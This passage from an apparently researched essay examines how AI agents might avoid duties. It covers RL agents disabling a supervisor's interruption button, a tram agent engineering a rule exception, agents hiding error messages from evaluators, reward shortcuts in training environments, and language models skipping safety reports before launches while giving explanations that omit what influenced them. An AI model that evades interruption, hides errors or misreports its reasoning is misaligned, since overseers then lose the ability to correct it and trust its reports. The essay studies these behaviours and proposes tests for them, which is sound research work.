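He trained 50 agents under each of three reward schemes. When agents were rewarded only at the end of a run, for satisfying the rule, their vacuity was on average 0.24 higher than that of other agents that performed equally well. When they also received credit for progress towards satisfying it, their vacuity was 0.17 lower. The result shows that an agent can earn a reward for satisfying a conditional rule either by avoiding the condition or by doing what the rule then requires, and that details of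 the training can determine which it learns. It doesn't show agents avoiding the first square to save effort, since both routes were equally long.

In another test, agents drove a taxi and had to visit a maintenance point if they entered a warning condition. Every agent learned to complete its trips without entering that condition, even those whose reward ignored the maintenance rule. The rule therefore can't have caused the avoidance. Bacchiani attributes it to the environment.

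In a third test, which is closer to the two roads, a supervisor can interrupt the agent before it reaches its goal, but the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. When the reward was for the task alone, pressing the button increased it, and 47 of 50 agents learned to press it. None did when the reward came from a rule that forbade pressing it. This is observed evidence that agents learn to prevent a trigger when it would reduce their reward. However, an interruption stops the agent by force, so the agents were avoiding something that would happen to them, not a duty they could fulfill or break. They were also very simple agents in small grids.

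Bacchiani advises developers to choose or retrain agents so that the conditions in their rules actually occur, and to add tests that force those conditions. For the delivery robot, such a test would involve sending it down Road A and seeing whether it stops. This would show what the robot does when it meets someone, but not whether it would choose Road A itself. Developers would also have to let it choose its route and count how often it meets anyone.

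*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a simpler check, which tests whether each condition in a rule ever occurred in the recorded behaviour. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that no equivalent exists for the hand-written pass-or-fail checks that developers typically place around AI agents. For example, if a check requires a fix for every bug an agent reports, an agent that reports no bugs will pass.

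Counting the situations that trigger an agent's duties does not show which of them it should avoid. A robot told to report any spill it causes should ideally have none to report, because it should avoid causing spills. But it should not avoid seeing them, and developers would have to make that distinction themselves.

### Making an exception apply

An agent can also escape a rule by bringing about one of its exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this "norm avoidance". In one example, a driverless tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. It earns more by carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late and then speeds. Unlike the robot on Road B, the tram enters the situation the rule covers, but only after making the exception apply.

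Alcaraz compared policies in six such cases, each with only a few states. The policy that earned the most reward behaved as he thought it should in only one. He then gave agents estimates of how far each action would lead them to break rules, or to bring about exceptions and use them, and made them minimise these before considering reward. Three versions of this method got four, five and six of the cases right.

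Under Alcaraz's definition, an agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. Applied to duties to help, this would make a robot responsible for not meeting anyone if another road would have made a meeting more likely. The robot would then count as avoiding duties on every road except the one with the most people in need, even if it had simply taken the quickest way. Alcaraz's best method partly deals with this by excusing an agent that caused an exception while pursuing another legitimate goal, but developers have to list those goals in advance.

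He also argues that artificial agents have no rights and should behave ideally, not merely permissibly. If he is correct, a person may be free to take the side street even though a robot is not.

### Learning from human text and human raters

Most language models, the systems behind chat assistants, learn from human writing before they learn from rewards. In that writing, many people say that they never saw the message, or that nobody asked them. A model trained to continue such text might learn the behaviour along with the excuse, and leave messages unopened when they are likely to contain a request. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it against the two-road explanation. An agent that avoided requests only because of rewards would stop once it was retrained with rewards that did not penalise helping. An agent that was imitating people might continue, especially in situations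 where people often make excuses, such as appeals for money.

Human raters could also teach avoidance by accident. Developers often ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. Raters can judge only what they see. In one example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), the human evaluator sees only a log of an agent's work, and the agent can hide error messages from the log. If the evaluator isn't sceptical enough about what is missing, hiding errors looks like the best policy. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing a trained agent.

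A similar argument applies to requests that never come. Suppose a customer-service agent answers a simple question and can then either say goodbye or ask whether the customer needs anything else. When it asks, four customers in ten bring up a harder problem. Raters give 9 to a short, successful conversation, 7 to one in which the agent helps with a harder problem, and 2 to one in which it refuses. The harder conversations get 7 because the agent seldom handles them perfectly. An agent that asks and then helps averages 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2, while one that says goodbye gets 9, so training on these ratings could teach it to say goodbye. The raters penalize refusals, but they don't see when a customer leaves with a problem unsolved. Similarly, people who hung up early in Gaertner's telephone experiment never had to refuse to help.

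The arithmetic follows from the marks, but the marks are invented, and real raters may give an agent credit for asking. Developers could check this by also having raters judge conversations after being told what the customer still needed.

### Why agents might not learn it

On the excuse account, people avoid duties to protect their self-image, a motive that an AI agent may lack. We don't know whether language models have anything like a self-image, but the robot on Road B does not need one to avoid a duty. If models lack a self-image, we should expect them to avoid duties only where avoidance is rewarded or where they are imitating people who avoid them, and not to be troubled by evidence that they are doing so.

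Training also often rewards helpfulness. An assistant that earns reward for good answers is like a robot that gets a bonus for each act of help, so it may benefit from receiving requests. An assistant that replies to one message at a time also cannot avoid being asked, because the user has already asked. The opportunity to avoid requests arises mainly for agents that choose what to read, whom to contact and when to stop. Rewarding these agents for each request they handle well does not always prevent avoidance. In the customer-service example, helping with the harder problem earned a fairly high reward of 7, but the agent still did better by not hearing about it. We can only guess how often ordinary helpfulness training has this effect.

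Finally, reinforcement learning can strengthen only what an agent does. If a robot never tries Road B in training, it cannot learn to prefer it, and if every training task begins with a request, the agent has no way to prevent one. Small advantages are also hard to detect. Average earnings on the two roads differ by only 0.2 per trip, while earnings on Road A vary between 10 and 6 depending on who happens to be there. It would take more than 300 trips along Road A to distinguish the difference from chance.

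However, developers often leave open routes that they did not know about. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 sets of environment code during a single training run, even though its developers had audited the environments beforehand. One coding environment revealed the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct solution in the project's history. These were shortcuts to a reward and not ways of avoiding a duty, but they show that designers can miss routes even after checking an environment.

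A route that an agent rarely takes at first may also become its usual one. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when models learning to write code came to rely mainly on such shortcuts. It found that the timing did not depend only on how often the models took shortcuts at the start of training, and that it varied a good deal between training set-ups and even between repeated runs. Developers could detect the shortcuts in that study. A detour around a duty would be harder to detect, so developers would be less likely to correct it before it became a habit.

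## What tests of AI agents have found so far

The robot that takes Road B is a hypothetical example. Researchers can find out whether real AI systems avoid duties only by giving them the chance to do so, and most tests of language models don't. One recent study comes close by letting models choose whether to read evidence that could oblige them to act.

### Launching without reading the report

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four language models play a manager about to launch an AI system. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, the model is a clinical director who can request a validation report on a new AI assistant for emergency triage or launch it immediately without the report.

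A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earns nothing. The points are only numbers in the prompt, so the study measures how models pursue a goal they are given. A model that asks for the report reads about a problem and then chooses to halt the launch, go ahead, or go ahead after a partial fix.

Tafveez varied the stated chance of a problem (10, 40 or 70 percent) and the seriousness of past problems (four levels, from a mislabelled setting to bias against a protected group). Models lost 0, 10, 30 or 60 points for looking at the evidence, or were warned that looking could set off a mandatory review and cancel the project. The evidence was a named report, a report that might exist, or loose project records. These conditions produced 900 scenarios across five fields, including fraud detection and drug discovery. Each model faced each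 scenario five times, for a total of 18,000 decisions across all models.

When the prompt offered a named report, Opus 4.8 asked for it in 96 percent of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 72 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68 percent and o3 in 48 percent. The seriousness of past problems had the largest effect on whether models asked. o3 asked for the report in 15 percent of runs when past problems had been trivial and in 89 percent when they had been grave, so it mostly skipped reports that it had reason to think were unimportant.

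The models usually responded appropriately to what they read. When the problem was serious enough to call for a halt, o3 halted in 88 percent of cases and the other models in 94 to 100 percent. This matters for duty avoidance because an agent that would ignore a duty has no reason to keep it from arising.

Raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 percent increased looking by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models that did not already look nearly every time. Tafveez contrasts this with how much the models discuss weighing the chance of a problem against the points lost by looking when they explain their choices. But a model that only tried to maximize its points would respond only a little more strongly, if the two graver kinds of problem always made a launch fail and the two milder kinds never did. It would gain nothing from learning of the milder problems. To learn of the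 graver ones, it would give up any of the four amounts when the chance was 70 percent, but no more than 10 points when it was 10 percent. Averaged over all combinations of problem and amount, its rate of looking would rise by 25 percentage points.

### The duty and its price

In a second experiment, Tafveez took 50 scenarios and changed only the passage about what looking involved. Looking either left the model's points unchanged or reduced them by 60. The prompt also gave one of three accounts of what would follow if the model found a problem. In the first, nothing followed, and the model could use the information as it liked. In the second, it had to address the problem before launching. The third added that addressing the problem might delay or cancel the project.

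When looking was free and created no duty, all four models looked every time. When looking created a duty and the models were warned about delay, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still looked every time, but Sonnet 4.6 looked in 90 percent of runs and o3 in 40 percent. With the duty but no warning, Sonnet 4.6 looked in 96 percent of runs and o3 in 86 percent. Charging 60 points to look had a much larger effect. Even with no duty, Opus 4.8 then looked in 72 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in about a third, and o3 in 18 percent.

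The table shows how the duty affected each model in the half of the experiment where it made a difference.

| If the model finds a problem | o3, looking is free | Sonnet 4.6, looking is free | GPT-5.5, looking costs 60 | Opus 4.8, looking costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing follows | 100% | 100% | 33% | 72% |
| It must address the problem | 86% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| It must address the problem, which may delay or cancel the project | 40% | 90% | 55% | 96% |

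Tafveez concludes that models skip evidence because looking is costly or because what they find could lose them the points for launching, and generally not because knowing would create a duty. The experiment clearly supports the first reason, since the cost of looking deterred all four models. It also shows that merely stating a duty does little to deter them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 even looked more often when there was a duty. Tafveez suggests that mentioning requirements may make looking seem like part of the procedure.

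It is harder to establish that the threat to the points matters and the duty doesn't, because the prompts never fully separate the two. Every prompt states that a delayed launch earns nothing. The version without the warning doesn't state that addressing a problem would cause a delay, but a model could infer it. o3's drop from 100 to 86 percent may therefore be a weaker response to the same threat to the points.

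A more basic difficulty is that a duty deters people partly through what it costs them. Free information cannot hurt someone who may do as she likes with it. A duty takes that freedom away. Let q be the chance that a launch fails if the system has a problem. Launching in spite of the problem is then worth

100 × (1 − q) − 150 × q = 100 − 250q

points on average, while fixing the problem and delaying the launch is worth nothing. A model that counts points and has to fix whatever it finds would therefore rather not look if it thinks q is below 0.4. The prompts give the chance that a problem exists but not the chance that it sinks the launch, so the model has to guess this from how serious past problems were.

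On this reading, o3 behaved like a dictator who does not press the button because sharing would cost her a dollar. She is still avoiding a duty, even though her motive is money and she would have no reason to avoid a duty that cost nothing. Tafveez's results count against the idea that models dislike duties in themselves, but they do not show that models never avoid a duty because of its cost. o3's 40 percent is some evidence that it did.

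The experiment is not strong evidence that o3 skipped the records to avoid a duty, because no version of it includes the threat without the duty. For example, a prompt could have said that searching the records may delay the project whatever the search finds. If o3 had skipped the records as often in that case, the duty would not be the reason. The closest comparison is the larger study's warning that asking for the evidence could trigger a mandatory review and cancel the project. That warning did not deter the models. Three of them looked almost every time, and o3 looked more often than it did at the ordinary prices. Similar threats therefore seem to have had opposite effects on o3, depending on their wording or on the scenarios.

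Tafveez also chose some of the 50 scenarios because models responded to how the evidence was presented, looking less when it was scattered through records. The percentages therefore don't show how often models skip safety evidence in general.

Another test took runs in which a model had not looked at the evidence and repeated them with the duty removed. In these repeats, o3 looked in 64 percent of 25 cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 8 percent of 25, and GPT-5.5 in none of 23. Tafveez takes this to mean that the duty seldom stops models from looking, with o3 as the exception. But GPT-5.5 had always looked when there was no penalty for looking, so its 23 cases must come from runs that deducted 60 points for it, and that penalty remained after the duty was removed. Its result is therefore little evidence of how it responds to duties. The result for o3 is stronger evidence, although removing the duty presumably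 also removed the threat of delay that came with it.

### What models write about skipping

Each model also had to explain its choice in a few sentences, and another language model sorted the explanations into types. It classified nearly every explanation for skipping as a weighing of costs and benefits, and none as strategic ignorance. Two people independently sorted a sample of the explanations, and their labels matched the sorting model's more than 90% of the time.

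However, an explanation counted as strategic ignorance only if it presented not knowing as useful in itself, for instance because a discovery would leave the manager responsible for a delay. Someone who wants an excuse is unlikely to write that down, and the dictators in Frankfurt who looked and then claimed ignorance did not.

Tafveez also found that the models' explanations did not reliably show what had influenced their decisions. When the prompt described the loose records as a report that might exist, 48 to 80 percent of selected decisions to skip became decisions to look, depending on the model. Only 20 to 68 percent of the new explanations mentioned the change. Tafveez accepts that models might avoid information for reasons their explanations leave out.

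The rewording had an effect similar to one in the human experiments, where a direct question or a separate screen changed how many people looked. Models may likewise skip some evidence because it isn't prominent, which has little to do with any duty that reading it would create.

### Games with money and contracts

A study closer to the experiments on people is under way. In *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, Hua (2026) has a language model play the hidden-information game and records whether the model looks up the recipient's payoffs and whether it takes the larger payment when the players' interests conflict. The registered study is due to run until the end of 2026.

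Hua asks whether people's pattern of avoidance can arise in something that has no self-image to protect. If the model left the payoffs hidden, that would show that the pattern does not require self-image, but the model might be imitating people, whose own reason for avoiding information could be different. The prompts also tell the model which criteria to use, so a model that skips the payoffs may only be applying the criterion it was given. The most informative result would be a model that, under the same instructions, shares when it sees the payoffs but leaves them hidden when it can.

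Other studies have had language models play the ordinary dictator game, in which players have no information to look up and cannot opt out. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide a sum, usually $10, with another participant. Most typically split it evenly, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. The models may favour fairness, or they may split evenly because it is the safe answer.

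An even split in the dictator game doesn't show whether a model would avoid the choice if it could. Many of the people who paid a dollar to leave the exit experiment had also decided to give. To detect avoidance, researchers have to compare what a model does with and without a way out, and the dictator game doesn't offer one.

Einwiller and colleagues found that a model's generosity can depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it before any user writes to it. Short prompts made little difference to most models, but the long one that DeepSeek uses for its own assistant made several models markedly more generous, including ones from Google and OpenAI. Wording mattered too. Google's Gemini gave away far more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". If researchers gave different instructions to a model that can avoid a choice and one that can't,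 they could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for avoidance.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a 2026 comparison of ten models with human players, found that four models were consistently more generous than people and two were consistently less generous. The generosity of the other four varied with the size of the sum.

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, studied how models behave when they can gain by breaking a rule. In one game, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them, but each can keep more by lying. Other games concern pollution and customers' privacy. Across these settings, nine models made the moral choice at rates ranging from 7.9 percent (Qwen-3) to 76.3 percent (GPT-4o-mini).

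The agents in these games always know what their choices will do, and they cannot leave. A model that lies about its earnings knowingly breaks a duty, so the results do not measure avoidance. They do suggest which models would gain from it. GPT-4o cooperated 20 percent of the time in a neutral version of the games and 68 percent of the time when the story gave it a moral reason to. Its payoff fell from 80 to 32 percent, on a scale where 0 is the worst it could have got and 100 is the best. A model like this would earn more if duties did not arise. Qwen-3 would gain little from avoidance, since it mostly breaks the rule and keeps the money.

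### A preference for doing nothing

Models that fail to help might also prefer not to act. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference with 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and her friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend is waiting for her decision, and the model has to say whether she should tell him to do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the model has to say whether she should stop him.

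Answering yes and then no consistently favors ending the deer's suffering, while answering no and then yes consistently favors leaving it alive. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer in pain in the first version and lets it die in the second. Its answers show no consistent view about the deer, only a preference for the driver doing nothing, which Lee and colleagues call omission bias.

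Among the eight main models that Lee and colleagues tested, the share of dilemmas in which a model answered no twice ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. Among five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, it ranged from 6 to 25 percent. The researchers had picked dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The eight models showed more omission bias on these, averaging 30 percent, than on a random sample from the larger pool, where they averaged 17 percent.

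Some of this may come from a tendency to answer "no", since doing nothing means answering "no" in both versions. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports research in which language models favoured inaction and also tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". The rates vary considerably with the instructions. Telling models to think step by step cut the average from 30 to 14 percent, but raised the share of dilemmas with two yeses from 6 to 14 percent. Telling them to imagine the reverse situation before answering raised the share with two noes to 57 percent.

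Even a test that measured an agent's preference for inaction perfectly would not measure duty avoidance. Once a driver has hit a deer and can see that it is suffering, any duty she has to it already applies, and doing nothing can only fulfil or break that duty. To avoid the duty, she would have had to drive on without looking in her mirror.

Avoiding a duty also often takes some effort or money. The shoppers in Boston walked further, and the dictators in the exit experiment gave up a dollar. Someone who preferred to do nothing would have used the usual door and met the collector. Avoiding a duty and preferring to do nothing can lead to the same result only when avoidance takes no effort, as when a dictator leaves a button alone. To tell the two apart, a test of AI agents has to include cases in which the agent must act to avoid the duty.

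### Testing whether an agent takes the detour

In Tafveez's study, the model is asked outright whether to open a document. None of the experiments above lets an agent do its work by a route where nobody will ask it for help.

Researchers could set up such a test in a simulated company. An agent has to gather figures for a report and loses a point for every step it takes. It can get the figures in the staff chat room, where a colleague asks it for urgent help in three visits out of ten. It can also search an archive, which takes a few more steps but where nobody asks for anything. Helping takes ten steps, so an agent that always helps loses an average of three extra points by using the chat room. The agent would learn the odds and step counts from its instructions or, in some versions, from earlier rounds.

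In some runs the archive would be closed, which would show whether the agent helps when someone asks. In the other runs, the agent could choose its route.

The instructions would say either that the agent must help a colleague who asks or that it may help if it likes. Independently of this, helping would either use up the agent's steps or pause the count until it had finished. Another version would have no colleagues, but the room would freeze for ten steps in three visits out of ten. This would use as many steps as helping does, without anyone in need, and so provide the comparison missing from Tafveez's experiment. The archive would take one, two, five or ten extra steps, so that avoiding the room would sometimes save points and sometimes waste them.

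The accounts of human avoidance then predict different things, if they apply to AI agents at all.

| Account | When the agent would use the archive | What would change its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Only when it must help and helping costs steps, and only when the archive takes one or two extra steps | It returns to the room if a further rule forbids staying away in order not to be asked |
| Pressure | Also when helping is free or optional, and more than when the room merely freezes | It returns if colleagues post their problems on a board and ask nobody in particular |
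| Excuse | More often when the archive has some other advantage it can point to | It returns if it must first record, for a supervisor, why it is choosing the archive |
| Inattention | Equally often in every version | It follows whichever route the instructions list first |
| Points alone | Not at all, because it uses the room and ignores requests | It starts to use the archive if refusing a colleague costs enough points |

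An agent that fits the norm row keeps its rule and otherwise saves steps, so it would treat the freezing room the same way as the colleagues. If it avoided colleagues more than it avoided freezes, something about being asked would be deterring it. The clearest sign would be taking ten extra steps to avoid a request that takes three, provided the agent could do the arithmetic. The freezing room would also show whether it could.

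The excuse row is the hardest to test. An agent that has to record its reasons may return to the room to look good to the supervisor, or because writing the reason down makes it notice a colleague's need. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having some agents write their reasons where nobody would read them.

Each version would need several wordings, given how much Gemini's generosity changed with the name of a currency. Researchers would also need about 300 runs of each version to distinguish an agent that uses the archive 20 percent of the time from one that uses it 30 percent of the time. Models may also recognise the set-up, since their training data probably includes descriptions of the human experiments. Using an unfamiliar story about a chat room would partly guard against this.

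Instructions and points in a prompt can only bring out what a trained model already tends to do. To test whether rewards can teach the detour, researchers would have to train copies of a model on the task, one group with the archive open and another with it closed, with the same penalty for ignoring colleagues. Afterwards, both groups would choose freely between the room and a quiet route that neither had seen, such as a library. If only the copies trained with the archive open chose the library, they would have learned something more general than going to the archive.
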